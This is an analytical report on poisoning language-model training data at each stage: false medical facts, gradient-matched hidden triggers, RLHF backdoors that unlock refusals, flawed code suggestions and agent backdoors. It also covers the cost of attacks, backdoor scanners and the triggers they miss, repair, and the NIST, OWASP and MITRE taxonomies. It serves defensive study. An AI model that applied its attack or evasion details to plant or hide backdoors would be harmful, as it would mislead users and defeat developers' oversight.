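A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, because no later dataset covers nearly as many subjects. Post-training mainly teaches the model how to behave, including when to refuse, what tone to take and how to call a tool. If this division is roughly right, poison should work best at the stage that teaches the knowledge or behavior the attacker wants to change.

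Attacks that plant false facts are probably better suited to pretraining. A model learns what a drug does from documents about the drug, and false documents can compete with the true ones. The developer's fine-tuning examples will rarely mention that drug, so they are unlikely to correct the error. Attacks that bias a model's preferences between products or people could suit either stage. A model also picks up these preferences from pretraining text, but developers may later train it to compare things even-handedly, and a poisoned fine-tuning set can teach slanted answers directly.

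Attacks that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse should work better in post-training than in pretraining. A base model hasn't yet learned to refuse, so pretraining poison has no refusals to weaken, and later safety training works against the attack. An attacker who poisons the safety training can teach the model an exception while it is learning to refuse.

An attack that degrades the model's output doesn't depend on what the model knows or how it has been taught to respond to users. If the damage depends on a trigger, clean data at either stage is unlikely to counteract it, so poisoning should work at either stage.

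The goal of making a model write insecure code is harder to match to one stage. Public code contains secure and insecure versions of the same routine, so a model pretrained on it can write both. The attacker only has to change which version the model writes in a certain context, and poisoning at either stage could plausibly do that.

Hu and colleagues backdoored an agent through its pretraining data, even though the model learns the format for issuing commands only after pretraining. Attacks on an agent's actions therefore don't seem limited to fine-tuning.

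### False medical facts

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a widely used training corpus (as described in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

The corpus was the Pile, a public collection of text. According to TechSpot, the team chose 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team generated the false articles with GPT-3.5 and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one field. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to give false information about the targeted topics, and they also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

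The team then lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, and over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper on one such test, in which the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles of misinformation cost $5 to generate.

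These error rates are hard to interpret because TechSpot doesn't give the rate for an unpoisoned model, and it's unclear from the passage Tangermann quotes whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Assuming both figures describe the same test, a relative increase would mean that a clean model makes errors in about 6.7% of answers and that the attack had very little effect. A rise in percentage points would put the clean model's error rate at about 2.2%, which would mean the poison tripled it.

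The researchers also estimated that attacking the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor instead needs a nearly fixed number of documents, but their trigger never appeared in clean text. False claims about vaccines compete with accurate articles, which are more numerous in a larger corpus, so a fixed share seems the safer assumption here.

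The $100 pays only for writing the articles, and the attacker would still have to get them into the corpus. NYU Langone, the hospital system where one of the researchers works, says the team showed how to hide fake articles in the invisible code of a web page, where a crawler might collect them. It also says the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. That is misleading, because the team altered copies of the Pile, and the Llama 2 figure is an estimate for an attack nobody carried out.

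The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, according to TechSpot, so these standard tests did not reveal the damage. A benchmark can easily miss this kind of poisoning if it has few questions on the affected topics, or if it is multiple-choice and the harm appears in free text.

Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt also failed to repair the models. This is expected given the division between the stages, since general instruction-tuning data contains little about vaccines or neurosurgery. The team had more success with a program that checks medical statements in a model's output against a validated database of medical relationships. NYU Langone reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, but doesn't say how much harmless content it flagged.

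### A response that the corpus never contains

A developer who knew about a false claim could search the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning that would defeat such a search. They taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although that sequence appeared nowhere in the training data. They intended the method for dataset owners, who could poison their data this way and later test whether somebody had trained a model on it without permission.

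The method relies on the fact that each piece of training text pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the direction in which the secret pair would push a model, then looked for other text that would push it almost the same way. They scored each candidate by

cos(g_secret, g_poison)

where the two g's are the gradients. The score is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. To a human reader, the resulting text is a jumble of words.

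Fragments of the secret can appear in the training data, even though the full sequence doesn't. The sample poison in the paper repeats several words from its secret sequence, including two that are adjacent in both. But the method can't depend on shared words alone, because planting pairs of words from the prompt and the response in random text had a much weaker effect on a 360-million-parameter model.

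The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up less than 0.005% of their training tokens. To test a model, the team gave it the secret prompt of 256 random tokens and checked whether each token of the response was among the model's most likely predictions (up to the top 20). With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token would be in the top 20 about 0.04% of the time, so even a few matches are strong evidence of poisoning.

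For the largest model, the team planted four secret responses of five tokens each. The probability that an unpoisoned model would match them as closely as this one did was about 10⁻⁵⁵. That would be consistent with about 17 of the 20 tokens appearing among the poisoned model's top 19 predictions.

That tiny probability is strong evidence that the model learned the association, but it doesn't measure how dangerous an attack would be. A token can be among the top 20 predictions and still almost never appear in the output. The paper includes an example of a model writing out its secret response, but it doesn't report an attack success rate.

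An attacker would also have to train a model similar to the target to calculate the gradients, and Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The poison transferred between models of different sizes, and poison made with the largest model worked better on the smallest than poison made with a model of that same small size. However, an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, and the team didn't test whether the association survives post-training.

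The experiment supports the idea that pretraining is a good stage for planting associations, including ones that no document states. It doesn't establish that someone could plant a meaningful false claim this way, because the responses were random tokens, whereas a false claim would have to compete with what the model had learned from other documents.

### Refusals and poisoned human feedback

Zhang and colleagues tested four pretraining attacks, and only the attack on refusals failed. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used a few dozen poisoned examples to get models to comply with harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, pursued the same goal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their study is the source of the 5% threshold that Clarke and colleagues cite.

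In this form of preference training, annotators choose the better of two answers, and their choices train a separate reward model that scores answers. The language model then writes its own answers and learns to write ones that score higher. Rando and Tramèr's attacker is one of the annotators. The attacker writes harmful prompts that end with a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better, but can't write the answers.

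The researchers simulated this by altering some of the roughly 42,500 conversations about harmlessness in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. When the trigger was present, that fell to 42.5% after training with 212 poisoned conversations (0.5% of the data), and to 28.2% with 5% of the data poisoned. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

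The language model was much harder to corrupt. Chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the conversations, or over 2,100, were poisoned. A likely reason is that the attacker has less control in the second step. The language model has to encounter the trigger, happen to write a harmful answer and receive a high score for it. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in this step, so the model encountered the trigger more often when the poison rate was higher.

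The attack worked at a lower poisoning rate of 3% if the model trained on the prompts twice, though not as well as with one pass at 5%. It also worked at 3% when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but the backdoor then had only a limited effect on other harmful topics.

Rando and Tramèr take the result with two passes as evidence that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. This evidence is weak because training twice on the same prompts may have less effect than training once on twice as many different ones. All the runs also used a dataset of the same size, so the poison count and rate rose together.

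The 5% threshold may not apply to developers who use direct preference optimization, as the Olmo 3 team did. That method has no separate reward model, so an attacker who mislabels a pair influences the language model directly. Fewer poisoned pairs might be enough, but Rando and Tramèr didn't test this.

Rando and Tramèr also tried supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, and found that 5% or even 10% poisoned data failed to create a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics. This seems to contradict the results of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning attack needed far less poisoned data. The starting models may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues began with a Llama model that already refused most harmful requests, so their trigger had refusals to turn off. Rando and Tramèr began with a base model, and fine-tuning alone left it considerably less harmless than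 reinforcement learning did. A backdoor that turns off refusals is hard to detect in a model that rarely refuses. Nobody has tested this explanation. A test would require poisoning both kinds of model with the same examples.

### Flaws in suggested code

Programs that suggest code as a programmer types were an early target for poisoning. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) considers an attacker who makes the model suggest an unsafe option when a programmer faces a security decision, such as choosing an encryption mode. The trigger is the surrounding code, which the victim writes. The attacker can also limit the attack to one organisation's code.

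The experiments used GPT-2 and a code-completion model called Pythia, which is unrelated to the Pythia family that Souly and colleagues poisoned. In three case studies based on real repositories, the model suggested the unsafe option in the targeted code with 100% confidence. In other repositories, its confidence in that option was lower than before the attack.

In a larger test, model poisoning raised the model's confidence in unsafe options from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases. These figures do not measure what poisoned training data can do, because in model poisoning the attacker tampers with the model itself.

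Researchers designed later attacks to make the poison harder to find. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) compares three of them with a new one, CodeBreaker. In all four, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on code that has been through a cleaning step. CodeBreaker uses a language model to disguise the security flaws so that detection tools miss them. If the fine-tuning code comes from public repositories, the attacker can publish poisoned code, as in an attack on pretraining, without needing a job with a data vendor.

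An unsafe suggestion causes harm only if the programmer accepts it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) tested this by giving developers poisoned coding assistants. All nine vulnerable solutions written with a tool that generated whole passages of code contained the unsafe code it had suggested, compared with three of eight written with a tool that completed code as developers typed. The numbers are small, but the difference may be because people check a long generated passage less carefully than a short completion. Today's coding agents write far more code at a time than either tool.

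These experiments don't establish whether a flaw planted in pretraining would survive the training of a modern coding agent. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and leave open whether an attacker could make an agent add subtle flaws suited to each codebase. This behavior would be harder to teach because the agent would have to work out a suitable flaw each time instead of recalling a fixed command.

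### The goals and stages compared

In the table, "shown" means an attack worked in a model with at least 7 billion parameters, and "shown only at small scale" means it worked only in smaller models. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed so far tried it, though others may have. Preference training includes RLHF and training on user ratings.

| Goal | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
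|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading output | Shown (Souly and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Shown (Wan and colleagues) | Untested |
| Planting false facts | Shown (Zhang and colleagues), and at smaller scale by Alber and colleagues | Untested | Shown (Hillel and colleagues) |
| Biasing preferences | Shown (Zhang and colleagues), though the effect mostly faded in Graf and colleagues' larger models | Shown (Bowen and colleagues) | Untested |
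| Unlocking refused requests | Failed (Zhang and colleagues) | Shown (Souly and colleagues; Tan and colleagues), but failed for Rando and Tramèr | Shown, with about 5% of the data poisoned (Rando and Tramèr) |
| Inserting flaws in code | Untested | Shown only at small scale (*You Autocomplete Me*), with mixed results in larger models (Bowen and colleagues) | Shown (Hillel and colleagues) |
| Making an agent act | Shown only at small scale (Hu and colleagues) | Shown only at small scale (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Untested |

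The agent backdoor from pretraining contradicts the prediction most clearly. The documents that worked best presented the command as a fact about what a situation requires, so an attacker can apparently plant an action during pretraining if they can express it as knowledge.

This also makes the failed attack on refusals harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used imitation chats for that attack, and imitation chats also failed almost completely in the agent experiment. The failure on refusals fits the prediction, but the cause could be the form of the poison or the weakness of the models rather than the stage.

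Planting false facts through preference training is another exception. Hillel and colleagues used user ratings to teach a model invented facts long after pretraining, the stage that is supposed to supply its knowledge. Some were about animals that don't exist, so nothing the model had learned in pretraining contradicted them. A false claim about vaccines would be a harder test, because the ratings would have to outweigh everything the model had already learned on the subject.

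Both exceptions suggest that the division between knowledge and behaviour is too simple. The content of the other training data about the same situation probably matters more. Hardly any clean examples involve an invented animal or a particular file path. If so, a code flaw planted in pretraining would be most likely to last where secure examples are rare, such as in code for an obscure software library.

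## Detecting and removing poison at each stage

Other things being equal, 250 poisoned examples are a smaller risk in a small fine-tuning set than in a web corpus, because the developer is much more likely to find them and can undo the damage with far less work.

### The odds of finding one poisoned example

Suppose a share f of a dataset is poisoned and someone inspects k examples chosen at random. Each inspection misses the poison with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one poisoned example is

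1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 250 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, f is 2.5%, and 100 inspections have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, it takes about 2.6 million inspections to have the same chance. A corpus of that size, at 1,000 tokens per document, is Chinchilla-optimal for a model with 13 billion parameters. The table extends the calculation to the Olmo 3 datasets, assuming one minute per inspection and 2,000 working hours a year.

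| Dataset containing 250 poisoned examples | Size | Inspections for a 92% chance | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning set | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 hours |
| Olmo 3 Think preference pairs | 200,000 | 2,000 | 34 hours |
| Olmo 3 Think fine-tuning examples | 2.27 million | 23,000 | 10 weeks |
| Corpus for a 13-billion-parameter model | 260 million | 2.6 million | 22 years |
| Olmo 3 pretraining corpus | 3.87 billion | 39 million | 330 years |

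A developer who finds one of 250 poisoned examples learns that the data is poisoned and may learn what to search for, but still has to remove the other 249. Reading the entire smallest set would take about 170 hours, which is feasible for most companies.

Assuming 250 poisoned examples at both stages makes poison look slightly easier to find in fine-tuning than it is, because some fine-tuning attacks need far fewer. With 50 poisoned examples among 10,000, 100 inspections have only a 39% chance of finding at least one, and raising that chance back to 92% takes about 500 inspections.

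### Poison that an inspector doesn't recognise

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every poisoned example they inspect. If they recognise only a share r of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − rf)ᵏ, and the number of inspections needed grows by a factor of about 1/r.

Furukawa and Oprea tested how much poison automatic screening catches. They mixed 100 of their poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and ran three programs that look for unusual text, each on the prompts, the answers, and the two together. They gave the programs an advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, knowing that about 2% were poisoned. Five of the nine combinations still caught no poison. The best caught 39% of it, and 63% of what that combination flagged was clean. A language model that judged each example's quality and safety caught 4% of the poison.

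A human reviewer might do better or worse than these programs. If r were 39%, 100 inspections of the small fine-tuning set would succeed 62% of the time instead of 92%. If r were 4%, they would succeed only about 10% of the time. For clean-label poison, r is close to zero, so more inspections hardly help.

### Cleaning the data

Developers have several other ways to look for poison, and most of them work differently on web pages and on fine-tuning examples.

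| Tool | Web corpus | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Show the page's address, but not who wrote a comment on it | Can show the supplier or account, so one bad example may lead to the rest |
| Filtering | Removes odd-looking text, but fluent poison can pass | Missed most of the poison in Furukawa and Oprea's test |
| Deduplication | Removes copies of a page, but not one comment posted under many articles | Removes repeated examples, but not varied ones |
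| Comparing page versions | Can flag recent changes | Useful only for examples taken from web pages |
| Human review | Covers a tiny sample | Can cover all of a small set |

False alarms are less of a problem for web text than for carefully written fine-tuning examples, which are a greater loss when deleted. The best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's test wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean examples, which would be over 3 million documents in a corpus of 260 million. Nobody could review that many, but a developer could delete them, since developers already throw away most of the pages they crawl.

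The poison that a filter misses is a harder problem, because it can be enough for the attack to work. Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned documents. If a filter removes 90% of them, an attacker who plants 2,500 still has 250 left, as does one who plants 25,000 against a filter that removes 99%. Filtering forces the attacker to plant more documents, but Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall (the share of the poison they catch) to stop the attack.

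How much poison a filter catches depends mostly on what the poison looks like. A quality classifier rejected all the poisoned text in *Winter Soldier*, but that text was easy to detect because Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise it. Hu and colleagues' imitation technical documents would be much harder to filter out.

Graf and colleagues point out that current filters weren't designed to catch attackers. They suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating pages with new user comments as riskier.

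They didn't test any of these defenses against an attack. Stripping comments would block the route they studied, but it would also remove some useful discussion. Comparing versions of a page would probably raise many false alarms, because honest people add comments too. Comparing versions seems better suited to expired domains, where the whole page changes, but a page that is new to the crawl has no earlier version to compare. Content hashes and better-timed snapshots help only with some kinds of datasets. Rewriting pages removes odd triggers more reliably than it removes false claims.

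A stricter policy, which Hu and colleagues list among the possible defences, would be to prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous text. This would be hardest on developers of models for smaller languages, who have less text to spare.

Source records are more useful in fine-tuning. If a developer finds a poisoned example, they can use the records to trace it to a vendor, account or public dataset, then inspect everything else from that source. But knowing the source of an example doesn't show that it is clean, and an attacker with many accounts could spread the poison among them.

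### Searching the finished model for a backdoor

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training data, so they can only test the model itself. Ordinary capability tests don't reveal backdoors, because backdoored models score about as well on them as clean ones.

The best-documented scanner comes from Microsoft. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues exploit the fact that a backdoored model often memorises its poisoned examples. They give the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. They then collect the phrases that keep recurring and test each as a possible trigger, using the score

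γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are weights chosen by the researchers. A measures how much attention the model pays to the phrase while processing the rest of the prompt, and H measures how unpredictable its answer is. D is higher when the model's usual answer remains probable. (The full version of H also penalises empty and repetitive answers.) A real trigger tends to give a low score, because the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt and produces a predictable answer unlike its usual one. Finally, the scanner tries out the ten phrases with the lowest scores to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

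The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would clear all 13 about half the time. At that 5% rate, if one model in a thousand on a public site had a backdoor, the scanner would raise nearly 60 false alarms for each backdoor it caught.

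The scanner can extract memorised text without knowledge of the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but they used different weights and a different final test for each of the two backdoors. They tested for the fixed sentence by checking whether answers to different questions became alike, and for insecure code by checking whether a security checker found at least twice as many flaws. Finding an agent backdoor would presumably require another test that looks for dangerous commands.

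The scanner BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token as a possible start of that response and checks whether the model continues the same way whatever the prompt. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, compared with 0.61 for older methods. At 0.98, a backdoored model would score higher than a clean one 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

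BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It caught 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini (their scanner caught 100%), 77% of those based on Llama 3.1 8B (theirs caught 83%) and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model (theirs caught 67%). BAIT's percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed, so they may come from a slightly different set. BAIT also depends on a fixed response. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT produces false alarms and misses on models that write code, and attributes this to code's structure.

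*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, without running the model on any prompts. The method detected every backdoor in the paper, but it also flagged two clean models that were unusual only in being trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes eliminated these false positives, though the threshold for Qwen models is still based on a single clean model.

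Two other projects show how much a detection rate can leave out. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is about backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing the weights. In its first test, its scanner identified all three backdoored models but rated all five clean ones "suspicious". *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as prompts, which requires no access to the weights.

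| Scanner | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed sentence | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 models | No separate figure |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after rescaling |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, first test | 3 of 3 models | 5 of 5 clean models "suspicious", none "backdoored" |
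| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | 5 of 6 model designs, but on only 19% of prompts | 2 |

### What the scanners would miss

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning or edited weights, so the results provide little evidence about poison from a web corpus. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples, using the same trigger and response each time, and trained until the model stopped improving. This makes memorisation very likely. A model that sees 250 poisoned documents once each, scattered through a web corpus, may remember much less of them and might not reproduce them when given chat formatting.

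A method that examines the changes made by fine-tuning is limited when the backdoor was already in the base model, because the backdoor is then in both models being compared. The developer would need a clean base model for the comparison, and after a pretraining attack they don't have one.

Triggers that aren't fixed strings are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's freely generated text would reveal a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone. Only one of 512 texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's scanner, so it isn't a full trial of that scanner, but it casts doubt on the scanner's underlying idea for such triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the planted behaviour, tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. They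 succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A tester doesn't always need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time in one very small model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words could also set off the planted behaviour. How closely the input must match the trigger varies between models, and an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble it. Clean data may have the same effect by accident, since it made backdoors more precise in some of the fine-tuning experiments.

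Catching a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some were trained on general contrasts unrelated to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a serious drawback before release but matters less in a deployed model, where the attacker supplies the trigger. The results come from models with deliberately planted backdoors, so they may not carry over to subtler backdoors.

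### The cost of repair

A developer who finds poison in fine-tuning data can delete it, then repeat fine-tuning and the later steps. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, repeating all of post-training would take at most 220,000 processor-hours. Training a new base model would take up to 1.2 million processor-hours, and post-training would then have to be repeated too.

Retraining a small research model from scratch takes little compute. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four machines, or roughly 290 processor-hours if each machine had the usual eight processors. The Olmo base model took up to 4,000 times as many processor-hours.

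Restarting from a saved checkpoint could avoid some of this cost, but not much if the poison is scattered. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, the first will appear on average after 0.4% of the run. A checkpoint saved after 100 of them might be safe enough, since 100 documents weren't enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. Using it would save about two fifths of the run, but 100 documents might be enough to plant a different behaviour.

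Retraining also works only if the developer has found the poison. If a scanner recovers the trigger, the developer can search the corpus for it and delete the documents that contain it. Such a search would fail against the method in *Winter Soldier*.

The cheaper alternative is to train the behaviour out of the finished model. This is quickest when developers know the behaviour and can train directly against it. But training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour can backfire. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in *Sleeper Agents*, this training made the backdoors harder to detect.

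Some newer methods don't require the developer to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training. This made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger makes a harmful request look much like a harmless one inside the model, and it proposes targeting this effect by removing selected neurons. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the developer can use against the backdoor.

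Developers can't safely assume that any of these defences will work on an unfamiliar attack. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and that results also depended on the model. A developer who never learns the trigger also can't easily check whether a repair worked.

### Limits on what an agent may do

If neither the data nor the model can be trusted, a developer can still restrict what an agent can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. A separate classifier can check each action before the agent carries it out. These measures work the same way whichever training stage the poison came from, and they don't require finding the trigger. However, they don't stop a chatbot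 from giving false medical advice, and a flaw in code the agent was asked to write could easily pass as normal work.

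## How NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS divide poisoning

A company that finds poison in a model needs shared terms to explain the problem to its suppliers and customers. Three organisations publish such terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, lists the main risks in applications built on language models. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

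NIST sorts poisoning mainly by the damage it does and by what the attacker controls, and discusses pretraining and fine-tuning only in the accompanying text. OWASP has a single entry for poisoning and mentions both stages in it. ATLAS divides poisoning by what the attacker does, with separate techniques for poisoning training data, publishing poisoned datasets and altering models.

### Editions of the NIST taxonomy

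Oprea and Vassilev (2023) released a first draft of the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for comment in March 2023. The first final edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) came out in January 2024, although its document number ends in 2023. A second edition with the same title (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) replaced it in March 2025, with new co-authors from the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Both editions are voluntary guidance.

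Each edition has one taxonomy for predictive AI, which sorts or scores things (as a spam filter does), and another for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The two share many terms but treat training differently.

### One training stage for predictive models

For predictive AI, both editions describe a single training stage followed by deployment. The sentence introducing these stages referred to machine learning in general in 2024, but Vassilev and colleagues narrowed it to "predictive machine learning" in 2025.

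The taxonomy then divides poisoning by its effect and by the attacker's powers. The 2025 edition also gives each type of attack an identifier.

| Attack | Identifier | What the attacker controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Training examples | The model gets worse in general |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Training examples, but not their labels | The model gets worse, or gives chosen wrong answers |
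| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Training examples | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Training examples and later inputs | Wrong answers when the trigger is present |
| Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 | The same, but not the labels | The same |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 | The model's parameters or components | Depends on the attacker's goal |

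NIST gives model poisoning three identifiers because it sorts attacks by goal first. The first covers attacks that make a model useless, the second covers attacks that make it give the answers the attacker wants, and the third covers altered models that come from a supplier.

Fine-tuning does come up in the predictive half, both as a setting in which researchers tested attacks and as a way to repair a model after someone detects a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Koh and Liang, who made poisoned examples for a pretrained model that a developer then fine-tunes. Shafahi and colleagues attacked both fine-tuning and training from start to finish. Other researchers designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers on clean data. NIST classifies the first two attacks as targeted poisoning and the third as backdoor poisoning. Research on image classifiers had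 therefore already distinguished between training stages, but the distinction did not affect NIST's categories.

The definition of a backdoor also comes from that research. According to both editions, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. This fits an image classifier, where the attacker typically adds a small patch to some training images and later to the image they want the model to misread. It doesn't fit every language-model backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with an ordinary string as the trigger, the string appeared in the victim's own requests, so the attacker didn't need to control any input after training.

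### Pretraining and fine-tuning in the 2024 edition

Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2024 that generative AI is often trained in "two distinct stages", first by pretraining a foundation model and then by fine-tuning it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt to particular uses.

NIST's taxonomy treats pretraining and fine-tuning very unequally. It describes foundation models as "especially susceptible" to poisoning because developers collect pretraining data from a wide range of public sources. It cites research showing that an attacker could cause targeted failures by poisoning 0.001% of an uncurated web-scale dataset, and that buying a few expired domains could be enough to carry out such an attack.

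NIST's only sentence on fine-tuning says that it "may also be susceptible" to poisoning by an attacker with the more usual knowledge and powers described for predictive AI. This is reasonable, because a set of prompts with example answers is much like a set of labeled pictures, and an attacker may or may not control the answers, just as with labels. Wan and colleagues distinguish dirty-label from clean-label poison in instruction data, as NIST does for classifiers.

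The contrast between "especially" and "also" suggests that pretraining is the more vulnerable stage, but the evidence cited covers only pretraining, so it can't show which stage is easier to attack. Researchers who have compared access to the two stages disagree, mostly because they consider different victims.

The 0.001% figure also shows how much the 2024 edition relied on rates. The edition puts the text needed to train a model with 500 billion parameters at 11 trillion tokens. If the 0.001% is a share of tokens (the passage doesn't specify), an attacker would need 110 million poisoned tokens, or about 65,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their gibberish backdoor needed no more than 250 documents in every model they tested, though the largest had only 13 billion parameters.

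### What changed in 2025

In the second edition, Vassilev and colleagues dropped the phrase "two distinct stages" and the 0.001% figure from the same passage. They now write that generative training "often consists of" pretraining and fine-tuning. They give no reason for the new wording, which could reflect a different view of how many stages there are or just an editor shortening a sentence.

A new diagram divides the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, into four steps, which are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It presents the web data for pretraining as low in quality and large in quantity, and the data for the later steps as high in quality and small in quantity. People wrote the comparisons and prompts. The diagram fairly shows how the two kinds of data differ, but it is dated in one respect, because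 other models wrote most of the example answers for Olmo 3 Think.

The most important addition is a sentence about data poisoning in "other stages of the LLM training pipeline". Vassilev and colleagues name instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They explain that developers of these datasets "may intentionally source data from a large number of human participants". So in the 2025 edition, poisoned data can enter pretraining through strangers' web pages and the later stages through paid or volunteer contributors.

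The 2025 edition also separates poisoned data from poisoned models, with a heading for each. The 2024 edition covered both under one short heading on supply-chain poisoning, where Vassilev and colleagues wrote that replacing the content at an expired web address could lead to targeted, backdoor or model poisoning. Calling this model poisoning didn't match their own definition, since someone who buys an expired domain never touches the model's parameters. The 2025 edition lists buying domains only under data poisoning.

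| Subject | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of generative training | "Two distinct stages" | Pretraining and fine-tuning, with a diagram of four steps |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Foundation models "especially susceptible" | Scraping public sources increases vulnerability |
| Poisoned data in later training | One general sentence about fine-tuning | Names instruction tuning and human feedback |
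| Altered models | Under the same heading as poisoned web data | Under their own heading |
| Attacker's control of a generative model's parameters | Not in the list of capabilities | In the list of capabilities |
| Identifiers | None | One for each type of attack, none for a training stage |

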